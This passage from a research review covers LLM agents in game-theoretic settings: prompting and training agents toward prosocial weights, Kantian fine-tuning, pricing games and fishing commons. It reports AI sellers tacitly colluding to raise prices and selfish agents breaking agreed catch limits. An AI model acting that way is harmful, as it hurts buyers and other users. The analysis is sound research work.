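Prompts can reliably produce a few broad types in many settings, but the evidence for finer control is much weaker. The strongest evidence comes from the centipede game, where average play changed gradually with the angle. However, the Port of Mars results and the recovered weights suggest that models do not clearly distinguish the levels between the extremes.

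Modest changes in wording seem to make little difference. Phelps and Russell varied the descriptions themselves, along with capitalization, pronouns, and the labels and order of the options, and prosocial characters still cooperated more than selfish ones. Yadav and colleagues found that changing their prompt template had no significant effect. In the centipede game, the improvement was usually similar whether the model acted as a participant or predicted what one would do. Abels and colleagues used only one wording per persona, so their more precise estimates may be specific to those sentences.

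Changing the game's payoffs can disrupt the effect of a prompt far more. In the experiment where Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish. At the two smallest scales, Claude, Gemini and GPT cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, while the prompts made no difference for GPT. Qwen and Grok cooperated substantially more with the selfish prompt at every scale.

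The threat of retaliation may explain why selfish agents cooperated, but not why agents told to be cooperative did so less often. Han and colleagues could not identify the cause of that lower cooperation. Their result is the strongest reason not to assume that a prompt that works in one game will work in another, since even the direction of its effect may change.

A better test would ask for weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in several wordings and vary the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating in a one-shot game. If the prompts controlled the degree of concern, each agent would switch from cooperating to defecting near the point its weight implies. Until a model passes such a test, a designer who needs cooperation has reason to ask for equal concern. That weight is well above most thresholds for cooperation, but it also leaves the agent open to exploitation.

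## Training a model on the sum of both players' payoffs

A training reward can set the prosocial weight as a number, whereas a prompt leaves the model to interpret phrases such as "equal concern". In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model to play the prisoner's dilemma and rewarded it with the sum of both players' payoffs, which is a prosocial weight of 1. They trained other copies of the model on their own payoff, on a penalty for betraying a cooperator, or on both. The model trained on the summed reward cooperated almost always, even with defectors and even in a game where defecting would have raised the total payoff.

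### How the training worked

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold weight is 1/3 whatever the opponent does. The prompt described a general decision problem and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection, to keep the model from repeating text about the game from its training data. Cooperating was "action1" and defecting was "action2". The model received no history beyond the previous round.

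Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each starting from a random set of previous moves. The model played five rounds against a tit-for-tat player, or three against another language model that was learning at the same time. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the model's parameters to make moves with higher rewards more likely. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two action names. Tennant and colleagues limited each answer to the length of an action name, so the model could not reason in writing before it chose.

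*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead uses supervised fine-tuning to give a model similar preferences.

### Four rewards

The first reward is the agent's own payoff, and the second is the sum of both payoffs. The third follows a norm against defecting on a cooperator. It is −3 if the agent defects after the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The fourth adds this penalty to the agent's own payoff. In a round that follows cooperation by the opponent, the rewards are:

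| Agent's move | Opponent's move | Own payoff | Summed payoff | Norm | Own payoff + norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

If the opponent defected in the previous round, the norm reward is 0 in every row and the last column equals the agent's own payoff.

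Under the summed reward, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting, whatever the opponent does now or did before. Training on it therefore never rewards the model for responding to the opponent's moves. Any weight above 1/3 on the opponent's payoff would also have favoured cooperation in every round, so the agent's choices in this game cannot show that it learned a weight of 1.

The norm reward penalizes an agent for defecting after its opponent cooperates, but favors neither move after the opponent defects. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat therefore both avoid the penalty entirely.

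The combined reward acts like a prosocial weight of 1 on the opponent's payoff after the opponent cooperates and 0 after it defects. This is because defecting always lowers the opponent's payoff by 3 points in this game, so a penalty of 3 affects the agent's choice in the same way as a weight of 1. In any single round, the agent does best under this reward by copying the opponent's last move. A smaller penalty would have led to the same policy, since defecting gains the agent only 1 point.

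### What the agents learned

The agent trained on its own payoff learned to defect against tit-for-tat, a poor strategy over many rounds, as the first section showed. An agent that values the next round at more than a third of the current one does better by cooperating, although Tennant and colleagues describe defection as an equilibrium against tit-for-tat. The agent probably learned to defect because PPO, as researchers usually apply it to language models, scores each answer separately, so the model gets no credit when its cooperation leads the opponent to cooperate in the next round.

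The agent trained on the summed reward learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat because its reward included the opponent's points. It was probably not cooperating to secure its own future payoffs, since the agent rewarded only for its own payoff was short-sighted and never learned to cooperate.

The agent trained on the norm soon learned to avoid defecting against a cooperator, and did so nearly 100 per cent of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward did not require this. The agent with the combined reward also avoided defecting against cooperators, but overall it cooperated only about half the time. A tit-for-tat player could produce this rate without choosing at random. If two tit-for-tat players start from random previous moves, some pairs cooperate throughout, some defect throughout and some alternate, so the average cooperation rate is one half.

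Training two models against each other gave results similar to training against tit-for-tat for the own-payoff and norm rewards, but agents trained with the summed or combined reward defected slightly more often.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether an agent could unlearn selfish behavior. They trained the model on its own payoff for 500 episodes, then on either the summed reward or the norm for another 500. The agents partly unlearned defection, but by the end of training they cooperated less than agents that had never trained on the selfish reward, possibly because they had only half as much prosocial training. In the later tests, the retrained agents played much like those trained only on a prosocial reward, so the selfish training seems to have had little lasting effect in these games.

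### Cooperating when it lowers the total

A model that had learned to value the total payoff would choose differently in a game where cooperation lowers that total. Tennant and colleagues tested the trained agents in the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, labeling cooperation "action3" and defection "action4". The opponent moved at random, so the agents had to respond to both cooperation and defection.

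The four new games were the stag hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. In Defective Coordination, the total payoff is highest when both players defect, so "cooperate" is only a label for one of the actions.

The agent trained on the summed reward cooperated almost every time in all five games, whatever its opponent had done. In Defective Coordination, this defeats the purpose of the reward. Suppose two players get 4 points each if both defect, 1 each if both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. Against a random opponent, defecting produces an average total of 4 and cooperating an average total of 1, so an agent that maximised the total would defect in every round.

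The scores for the other games are harder to interpret. Tennant and colleagues measured "regret", the difference between the highest reward an agent could have earned and what it did earn. For the summed reward, they adjusted regret to allow for the different totals available in each game. The agent trained on that reward had less of this adjusted regret than the other agents in most games, but it did worse in the three coordination games, which include the stag hunt, than in the prisoner's dilemma.

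Some of this regret is unavoidable against a random opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates produces a total of 6 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 5. No agent can do better against this opponent, yet 5 is still 1 point below the game's maximum. In Bach or Stravinsky, every strategy matches a random opponent's choice half the time, so a poor score is little evidence of a bad strategy. The failure is clearest in Defective Coordination, where a better choice was available in every round.

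Tennant and colleagues suggest two explanations for the constant cooperation. The model may have learned to cooperate regardless of its goal, because it trained on a single game in which mutual cooperation was best. Or it may have been unable to use the opponent's previous move. The second explanation is less convincing, because the same model did respond to that move when its reward depended on it. Also, a random opponent's previous move gives no information about its next one, so the agent could have maximised the total payoff in Defective Coordination without using the previous move.

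Another test supports the first explanation. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the agents' behaviour changed, and they concluded that the model could not reason about the two names in reverse. The model had evidently attached a meaning to each name during training and did not use the payoffs in the prompt to work out the new meanings. The new names in the main tests only partly avoid this problem because cooperation still had the lower number. An agent that had learned to prefer the lower-numbered action would also have cooperated in every game.

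The norm-trained agent generalised much better. In all five games it almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated, and it mostly defected after a defection. But its task was also easier, because the norm refers only to the opponent's last move, so an agent can follow it in a new game without reading the new payoff table. To maximise the summed reward, an agent must work out which action raises the total, and training on a single table never tested that ability.

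To compute the summed reward, the designer also has to know or estimate the opponent's payoff. The norm-based reward requires only a record of the opponent's last move, but someone has to decide which moves count as defection. That is simple when the game has two labelled actions, but in a negotiation it may be harder than counting points.

### Which agent a selfish partner can exploit

A selfish partner has a strong incentive to defect against the agent trained on summed payoffs. The table compares three simplified policies over ten rounds and lists the agent's points first. The middle policy, tit-for-tat, is an idealised version of how the norm-trained agent played in the tests.

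| Agent's policy | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates (summed payoff) | 0, 40 | 30, 30 |
| Tit-for-tat (norm) | 9, 13 | 30, 30 |
| Always defects (own payoff) | 10, 10 | 40, 0 |

Against the first policy, the partner gets 10 more points by always defecting than by always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, it gets 17 fewer.

The norm-trained agent can discourage exploitation without retaliating every time. Suppose it always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. A partner that defects gains 1 point immediately but loses an average of 3 × (1 − q) points in the next round, because the agent is less likely to cooperate. Defection therefore benefits the partner only if q is above 2/3, or in the last round, when the agent can no longer respond. An agent that mostly defects after a defection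 has a q well below 2/3.

The agent's protection against defectors is partly luck, however, because a version that forgave every defection would have earned the same norm reward. During training, the agent had leaned towards cooperation in general. Training against tit-for-tat also gives a cooperative agent little practice with defectors, since, apart from the random start, its opponent defects only after the agent does.

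Tennant and colleagues also trained agents against opponents that always defected or moved at random. Training against a constant defector makes an agent more cautious only under some of the rewards. With the summed reward, cooperating with a constant defector earns 4 and defecting earns 2, so the agent learns to accept being exploited. With the norm reward, both moves earn 0 once the opponent has defected, so the agent learns nothing about how to respond. The agent learns to defect only with the own-payoff and combined rewards, where defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating.

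A random opponent gives the agent practice with both cooperation and defection. The combined reward then favours tit-for-tat, while the summed reward still favours constant cooperation. With the norm reward, the agent again learns not to defect against cooperators but gets no guidance on how to treat defectors. Of the three prosocial rewards, the combined one most dependably protects the agent from defectors because it trains the agent to retaliate.

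Retaliation lowers the players' total payoff if it does not change the other player's behaviour. Against a random opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates averages 1.5 points per round and its opponent 3.5. A tit-for-tat agent and its opponent average 2 points each, so the agent gains half a point per round but the total falls from 5 to 4. A random opponent never learns to cooperate in response to retaliation, so these tests show the points lost but not the cooperation that retaliation can encourage. A random opponent also cannot deliberately exploit an agent, so the tests are a weak measure of how much a selfish partner could take.

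*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) similarly summarises earlier research on moral training, saying that it can encourage cooperation but may leave models more vulnerable to self-interested agents. The choice of reward matters here because models trained to follow a norm and models trained on a summed payoff can both cooperate with cooperators but respond quite differently to defectors.

### Larger models

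In later experiments, larger models also became selfish when their reward was their own payoff. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models started out with cooperative tendencies, but in all three games they ended up with the low payoffs of greedy play. Unlike the tit-for-tat player, their opponents were learning too, so they did not reliably return cooperation.

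Piche and colleagues also define a version of the training in which every agent's reward is the sum of all agents' rewards over the whole game. Their main proposal is a different method, Advantage Alignment, which trains agents to cooperate without making them easy to exploit. They found that agents trained on their own reward could exploit even GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with roughly 60 times as many parameters as Gemma2-2b, which cooperated too readily at its low reasoning setting.

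In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained models with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters, again against a tit-for-tat opponent, using a reward that adds moral judgements of the agent's actions to its own payoff. The largest model's accuracy on 200 questions about everyday morality and duty fell from 78 to 66.5 per cent, so training on a narrow game can change a model's answers to questions far removed from that game.

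Training can also have beneficial effects outside the game, but the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game for producing them. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on numerical games with explicit moral rewards reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not with two-player reciprocity games, and the difficulty of the games had to suit the model's ability. The result fits the failure in *Defective Coordination*, where a model trained on one simple two-player game learned an action but not the reason for it.

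In their position paper *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant et al. list simplicity, inflexibility and the inability to adapt to different users among the weaknesses of training with a fixed reward. For example, a company that wanted an agent to be generous with colleagues and guarded with competitors could not get both from one constant weight, whatever its size. They propose combining predefined rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences.

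The two-billion-parameter model shows that a numerical reward can change how a language model treats another player, without a few hundred thousand words of moral instruction. It is weaker evidence about how a current model would generalise. A model that reads payoff tables reliably and reasons before it answers might learn to maximise the total payoff, and so defect in Defective Coordination. It might also abandon a learned habit after reasoning about it, which the small model could not do because it could only name an action.

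The incentive to tolerate defectors comes from the reward and the opponents used in training, not from the model's size. Against an opponent whose behaviour never changes, retaliation can only lower the total in this game. A summed reward could favour retaliation if training rewarded whole games and the opponents learned from experience. Over ten rounds, always cooperating with a partner who always defects produces a total of 40 points, while tit-for-tat produces 58 if it leads a selfish partner to cooperate until the last round. An agent that recalculated its best move every round could not credibly threaten to retaliate, but training can commit an agent to retaliating before the game begins.

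## Fine-tuning on self-interested and Kantian utilities

In reinforcement learning, a model finds good moves by trial and error, while supervised fine-tuning can show it both the moves and the reasoning behind them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen (2025, revised in 2026) computed the best choices under two utility functions and trained copies of GPT-4o to imitate them. One function represents pure self-interest, and the other represents the preferences of *homo moralis*, a type of agent that economists study partly because it does well in evolutionary models.

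### What if everyone did the same?

Homo moralis maximises

utility = (1 − k) × own payoff + k × own payoff if the others acted as I do

The degree of morality, k, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that considers only the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. This resembles Kant's rule of acting only on principles that everyone could follow. The utility formula does not include the partner's payoff.

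In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 for any k, because the actual and hypothetical outcomes are the same. Defecting yields 5 but would yield only 1 if both players defected, so it is worth 5 × (1 − k) + k. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when k ≥ 1/2. If the partner defects, cooperating yields 0 but would yield 3 if both players cooperated, so it is worth 3k. Defecting is worth 1 for any k, so cooperating is at least as good when k ≥ 1/3.

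| Preference | Threshold with a cooperator | In this game | Threshold with a defector | In this game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w on the partner's payoff | (T − R) / (R − S) | 2/3 | (P − S) / (T − P) | 1/4 |
| Homo moralis with degree k | (T − R) / (T − P) | 1/2 | (P − S) / (R − S) | 1/3 |

A homo moralis agent can also be exploited. With k = 0.6, it cooperates with a partner it knows will defect, and gets 0 points while the partner gets 5.

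These thresholds apply to an agent that must choose one action with certainty. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, point out that the utility of homo moralis is curved in its own probability of cooperating, so randomising can give it higher utility than either action when T + S exceeds R + P, as it does here. Against a cooperator, an agent with k = 1/2 values either action at 3 but a coin toss between them at 3.125. If the agent may randomise, cooperating with certainty is best only when k is at least 2/3 against a cooperator, or at least 1/2 against a defector.

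With the payoffs Tennant and colleagues used for training (4, 3, 1 and 0), all four thresholds in the table equal 1/3, so their game cannot distinguish the two preferences, but a coordination game can. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. An altruistic agent that expects its partner to choose B also chooses B, however much it cares about the partner, because a mismatch leaves both with nothing. Homo moralis switches to A once k exceeds 1/2, since A would be better if both chose it, but both players get nothing if the partner does not switch too. Alger and Weibull conclude that morality can eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination games and altruism cannot.

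### Judging a plan instead of an action

Lu and colleagues trained their agents on a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player is equally likely to move first, so it needs a plan for what to do when moving first, how to respond to cooperation, and how to respond to defection.

The best plan depends on what the agent expects of others. Lu and colleagues took these beliefs from an experiment with people by Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*. On average, the participants expected 33 per cent of the others to cooperate when moving first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. With these beliefs and the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, four of the eight possible plans compare as follows:

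| Plan | Expected payoff | Payoff if both follow the plan | Utility at k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.88 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Cooperate first, defect when second | 1.58 | 2.5 | 2.04 |
| Cooperate first, copy when second | 1.25 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Always cooperate | 0.92 | 3 | 1.96 |

A selfish agent always defects. Homo moralis with a k of 1/2, the value used in training, cooperates when it moves first and copies the first player's move when it moves second. This strategy also beats the four left out of the table. Unconditional cooperation does equally well if both players follow it, because neither ever has to respond to a defection. Cooperating after a defection therefore adds nothing to the moral part of the agent's utility, and it loses points against actual opponents who defect.

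This gives homo moralis some protection that an agent with a fixed weight lacks. After seeing a defection, any fixed-weight agent with w above 1/4 still cooperates in this game, whereas homo moralis retaliates if it judges whole plans rather than single actions. It remains vulnerable when it moves first. With a k of 1/2, it cooperates and gets nothing even if it is sure that its partner always defects.

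The protection also disappears when players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. In one of Van Leeuwen and Alger's games, T, R, P and S are 90, 45, 15 and 10. Two cooperators get 45 each, but a defector and a cooperator average 50. Homo moralis can then prefer to defect when moving first and to cooperate after a defection, since everyone would average 50 if they all followed this plan. A selfish player would benefit from this cooperation when moving first, but would not cooperate after a defection when moving second.

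### Four hundred worked examples

For each utility, Lu and colleagues generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100. Each example described the agent's goals, the game, the calculation and the best plan. In one selfish example, with payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34, cooperating first is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16, while defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. The selfish agent therefore cooperates when it moves first and defects when it moves second.

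Many utilities lead to the same plan in a given game, so a model could learn the wrong utility from these examples. To reduce this risk, the researchers chose 320 of the 400 games because the intended utility and alternatives such as altruism or inequity aversion led to different plans.

They tested the models in 50 sessions of 18 games each. Six were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, with these average rates of cooperation:

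| Player | When moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish agent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kantian agent | 98% | 89% | 6% |

GPT-4o already looked like a conditional cooperator before training, but this depended on the wording of the instructions. In the main test, which used instructions reworded for language models, it cooperated after a defection 2 per cent of the time. With the original instructions for human participants, it did so 95 per cent of the time, which made it easy to exploit, although the payoffs were the same.

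Stating the preference in the prompt did not work well. When told to be purely self-interested, GPT-4o still cooperated in every game after its partner cooperated, although defecting would have earned it more. Fine-tuning removed this behaviour completely.

The selfish agent's first move is less convincing. The agent cooperated first in all six test games, although under the beliefs used in training this was the best choice in only one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was best. The agent had apparently learned a habit along with the calculation, as the small model trained on summed payoffs did.

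### The preferences before and after

Lu and colleagues summarised the choices with a utility function that has three parameters: envy (the dislike of having less than the partner), guilt (the dislike of having more) and k (the degree of morality). They fitted these and a noise parameter to the choices and stated beliefs in all 18 games.

| | Envy | Guilt | k | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
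| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Selfish agent (intended: 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Kantian agent (intended: 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

Guilt can be converted into a prosocial weight that applies only while the agent is ahead. Without the small Kantian term, a guilt of 0.61 puts a weight of 0.39 on the agent's own payoff and 0.61 on the partner's, so w is about 1.6. When GPT-4o is behind, its envy parameter makes the weight slightly negative. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) likewise found that most models favour equal splits in games similar to the dictator game, and that their estimated dislike of inequality is stronger than is usual in people.

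Training moved the Kantian agent's k most of the way to its target, but also gave the agent a considerable weight on guilt, which the examples were not meant to teach. The selfish agent's k rose when it should have stayed at zero. Lu and colleagues note that k is hard to estimate from the data when an agent expects others to behave as it does, because the actual and hypothetical payoffs are then nearly the same.

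The other 12 games give more direct evidence that neither utility transferred fully. In the trust game, the first player can invest, and the second then either shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. A selfish second player should never share, but the selfish agent shared 55 per cent of the time. In the ultimatum games, the first player offers either an equal split of 100 points or a smaller share. If the second player refuses the smaller share, each gets 10 points. When the smaller share was 15, the selfish agent refused it in every session, giving up 5 points to punish its partner.

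The Kantian agent had little reason to refuse such offers either. Someone equally likely to play either role averages 50 points whether everyone splits equally or everyone makes and accepts unequal offers. Homo moralis therefore has no particular preference for equal splits, and Van Leeuwen and Alger predict that it makes and accepts unequal offers. The trained agent always offered an equal split and accepted only 49 per cent of the unequal offers. Its expectation that others would often refuse can justify its offers but not its own refusals. It behaved more like a person who cares about fairness than the utility function behind its training examples would imply.

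### Self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues next gave the agents dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the first, a car must either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. GPT-4o and both trained agents judged swerving to be the moral choice in all 200 sessions, compared with about three quarters of human participants. This dilemma cannot show which utility an agent learned, because all three gave the same answer.

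In a second dilemma, each agent rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The selfish agent averaged 20 if it was riding with a family member and 87.5 if it was riding with a co-worker. In the same two cases, the Kantian agent averaged about 66 and 67, and GPT-4o before training averaged 66 and 71.

Lu and colleagues see the Kantian agent's consistent answers as a sign of a stable preference. However, GPT-4o gave similar answers without this fine-tuning, and the selfish agent's answers don't look self-interested. The selfish agent would die in both versions of the sacrifice, yet it expressed almost no interest in a car that always protected its passengers (0 and 1.4). The prompt also stated that the scenario was hypothetical and nobody would be harmed. OpenAI's earlier safety training may explain these answers better than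 fine-tuning on 400 prisoner's dilemmas does.

### Two sellers

The last test was a repeated pricing game. Two agents each sold a product that cost $1 to make, and buyers could choose either product or neither. In a single round, selfish sellers would each charge $1.47, but $1.93 would maximise their joint profit. The higher price raises that profit by 22.9, from 44.6 to 67.5, but buyers lose more, about 39 by the standard formula for this type of demand.

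Each pair played three runs of 300 rounds under each of two prompts. Both prompts asked for the highest long-run profit. One warned against undermining profitability, and the other encouraged risky exploration and mentioned that lower prices sell more. The average prices over the last 20 rounds were:

| Pair | Protect profits | Explore |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | $1.84 | $1.53 |
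| Two selfish agents | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two Kantian agents | $1.64 | $1.44 |
| Kantian agent, paired with selfish | $1.68 | $1.49 |
| Selfish agent, paired with Kantian | $1.66 | $1.48 |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which cooperated readily in the prisoner's dilemma, came closest to the monopoly price. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by three of the researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), describes this as a model that "cooperates with its rival". When a Kantian agent was paired with a selfish one, the Kantian agent changed its price less often and the selfish agent charged slightly less. At the average prices under the first prompt, the selfish agent would earn about 7 per cent more than the Kantian agent.

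The Kantian pair charged the least under both prompts, which Lu and colleagues consider consistent with Kantian preferences. But the utility they used for training contains only the seller's own profit. A seller who considers what would happen if its rival set the same price has a reason to charge more, because both would profit. In a single round, two sellers with a k of 1/2 would charge about $1.71, above the selfish price of $1.47. The Kantian agents' low prices therefore cannot come from the intended utility alone. They may be partly due to chance, since there were only three runs per prompt, or the training may have given the model a broader idea of moral behaviour that includes fairness to customers.

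### Whose welfare counts?

These prices are a reason to object to any prosocial weight. In a market, the sellers are the players and the buyers are outsiders, so sellers who care about each other may cooperate at the buyers' expense.

The simplest example is a Cournot market, in which two sellers choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. Let the price be a − q₁ − q₂, with no production costs. Seller 1 puts a weight of w on its rival's profit and maximises

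(q₁ + w × q₂) × (a − q₁ − q₂)

One more unit stops paying when a − 2q₁ − (1 + w) × q₂ = 0. If both sellers have the same weight, each produces a / (3 + w), and the price is

price = a × (1 + w) / (3 + w)

Selfish sellers set a price of a/3, while sellers with equal concern for each other set the monopoly price, a/2. Two Kantian sellers with k = w set the same price as two sellers with concern w for each other, because the two preferences have the same first-order condition in games like this one, as Alger and Weibull show.

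Suppose a is 12 and each seller can produce either 3 or 4 units. Each earns 18 if both produce 3, and 16 if both produce 4. If they differ, the one that produces 4 earns 20 and the other earns 15. Subtracting 15 from each payoff gives 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoffs of the familiar prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in that game can therefore be price-fixing, and we can't tell from the payoff table alone whether it is good for anyone other than the players. When both sellers cooperate by producing 3 units instead of 4, their joint profit rises by 4, but the buyers' surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, falls from 32 to 18.

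In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the price likewise rose from 5 to 7.5 as the two firms came to cooperate. Two sellers who followed an instruction to maximise the group's total, like the one Huang and colleagues gave their prosocial agents, would form a cartel.

A prosocial seller also doesn't help buyers by competing with a selfish one. If only one seller puts a weight of 1 on its rival's profit, that seller ends up producing nothing and the selfish rival sells 6 units at the monopoly price, which leaves both the prosocial seller and the buyers worse off.

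The obvious reply is to count the buyers too. If each seller puts a weight of w on the sum of its rival's profit and the buyers' surplus, each produces a / (3 − w), and the price becomes a × (1 − w) / (3 − w). It now falls as concern increases:

| Sellers' concern (a = 12) | Price | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 64.0 |
| Rival only, w = 0.5 | 5.1 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
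| Rival only, w = 1 | 6.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 54.0 |
| Rival and buyers, w = 0.5 | 2.4 | 23.0 | 46.1 | 69.1 |
| Rival and buyers, w = 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

So the objection is to a weight that covers only the players, not to concern for others. But counting everyone requires the agent to know who is affected and by how much. This is manageable for a small price change in this market, because a one-cent rise costs buyers roughly one cent for every unit they now buy. For larger changes, the agent has to estimate how demand responds. It may also need to consider people who never buy the product, such as those living near the factory. The buyers' surplus also measures benefits by willingness to pay, which gives less weight to people with little money.

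A company also has little reason to deploy a seller with full concern for buyers, since in this example the seller would give the product away. Chen and colleagues propose addressing the problem outside the agent, by having a regulator require companies to test consumer pricing agents in simulated markets and compare their prices with the competitive level before deployment. The regulator would need to estimate the competitive price, but the agent would not need to identify the buyers or give weight to their interests.

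## Selfish agents in prosocial groups

Concern for the other players can harm people outside the game, as it did with the two sellers. Within the game, selfish players can harm a prosocial agent, and a single one can affect everyone in a group. There are three possible outcomes, which do not always occur together. The prosocial agent may earn less than the selfish one, it may earn less than it would by defecting itself, or the whole group may collapse and leave even the selfish agent worse off.

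### A lake with one selfish fisher

In GovSimContract, the fishing game of Huang and colleagues, five LLM agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches simultaneously, see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to that limit, but if it drops below 5 tons the lake never recovers. The game lasts at most 12 months, and the agents do not know when it will end. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake always refills and each catches 120 tons over 12 months.

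Suppose that one selfish agent takes 20 tons a month instead. The result depends on how the other four react:

| Monthly catch of each other agent | Selfish agent's total | Each other agent's total | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | at most 60 | at most 30 | empty in month 3 |
| 7.5 tons | 240 | 90 | lasts 12 months |
| 20 tons | 20 | 20 | empty in month 1 |

If the others carry on as before, the selfish agent catches more than they do, but at most half of the 120 tons it would have had with restraint. If the others cut back to 7.5 tons each, the lake survives and the selfish agent doubles its catch to 240 tons at their expense. If one of these four then takes 20 tons too, it also ends with 240 tons, provided the remaining three cut back again. If those three stay at 7.5, the lake is empty in month 3 and the second agent to take 20 tons gets at most 60, less than the 90 it would have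 had by staying at 7.5.

An agent with a weight of 1 cares only about the total catch, not who gets it, and that total is 600 tons whenever the lake stays full. Its best response to a selfish agent is therefore to catch less so that the lake stays full, even if the selfish agent takes 46 tons a month and leaves 1 ton for each of the others. Equal concern can save the lake this way, but only by letting the selfish agent gain from overfishing.

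### What happened in the fishing experiment

Huang and colleagues ran the game 900 times, with five models, three contract conditions, two kinds of regrowth, six settings labelled p0 to p5, and five repetitions of each combination. Each group had five agents, so the labels evidently give the number of prosocial agents, from zero to five. The stock doubled every month in half of the runs and grew by a random factor in the other half.

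Averaged over the contract conditions, moving from p0 to p5 raised the total catch by 119.6 tons and made the fish stock last 4.15 months longer. The extra catch is about a fifth of the 600 tons a group can sustainably catch in a year when regrowth doubles the stock. With random regrowth, both gains were nearly as large, at 109 tons and 4.01 months.

Contracts helped less. An unenforced contract, adopted by majority vote, added about 30 tons to the catch. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 27.7 tons when the stock doubled reliably, because the agents often set limits far too strict and rarely revised them. In three of five runs with prosocial GPT-4o agents and random regrowth, each agent caught only about a ton a month. Selfish agents tried to take too much in 28 per cent of rounds under enforced contracts and 39 per cent under unenforced ones.

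In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave groups of selfish Grok agents a fixed limit of 3 tons each. The agents broke the limit 51 per cent of the time when the prompt described it as enforced, and 85 per cent when it did not. But 3 tons is less than a third of the sustainable catch from a full lake, so many of these violations may have been harmless.

The gains from p0 to p5 come from comparing groups in which all five agents have the same goal. Huang and colleagues present their results for mixed groups in graphs, and their clearest statement about a lone selfish agent is in the paper's limitations. They write that "even a single defecting agent can cause collapse", and that its gains outpace those of the other players when it has no rival exploiters. They don't say there how often this happens, or whether the defector catches more than it would have by cooperating. As the lake example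 shows, an agent can do better than everyone else and still end up with less than if it had cooperated.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports results for groups that mix altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive agents. In one set of runs, groups that leaned altruistic always survived and had an average welfare of 216, while groups that leaned competitive survived 90 per cent of the time and averaged 195. Each average has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the difference in welfare could be due to chance.

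### Two players can punish each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has only one opponent, which makes it easier to distinguish earning less than another agent from losing by cooperating. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Of the three prompts they used, the default described the game, "refine" also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and "prose" first presented the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation.

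The table gives average points per round against an aggressive opponent. The last column is what an agent would have earned by being aggressive too:

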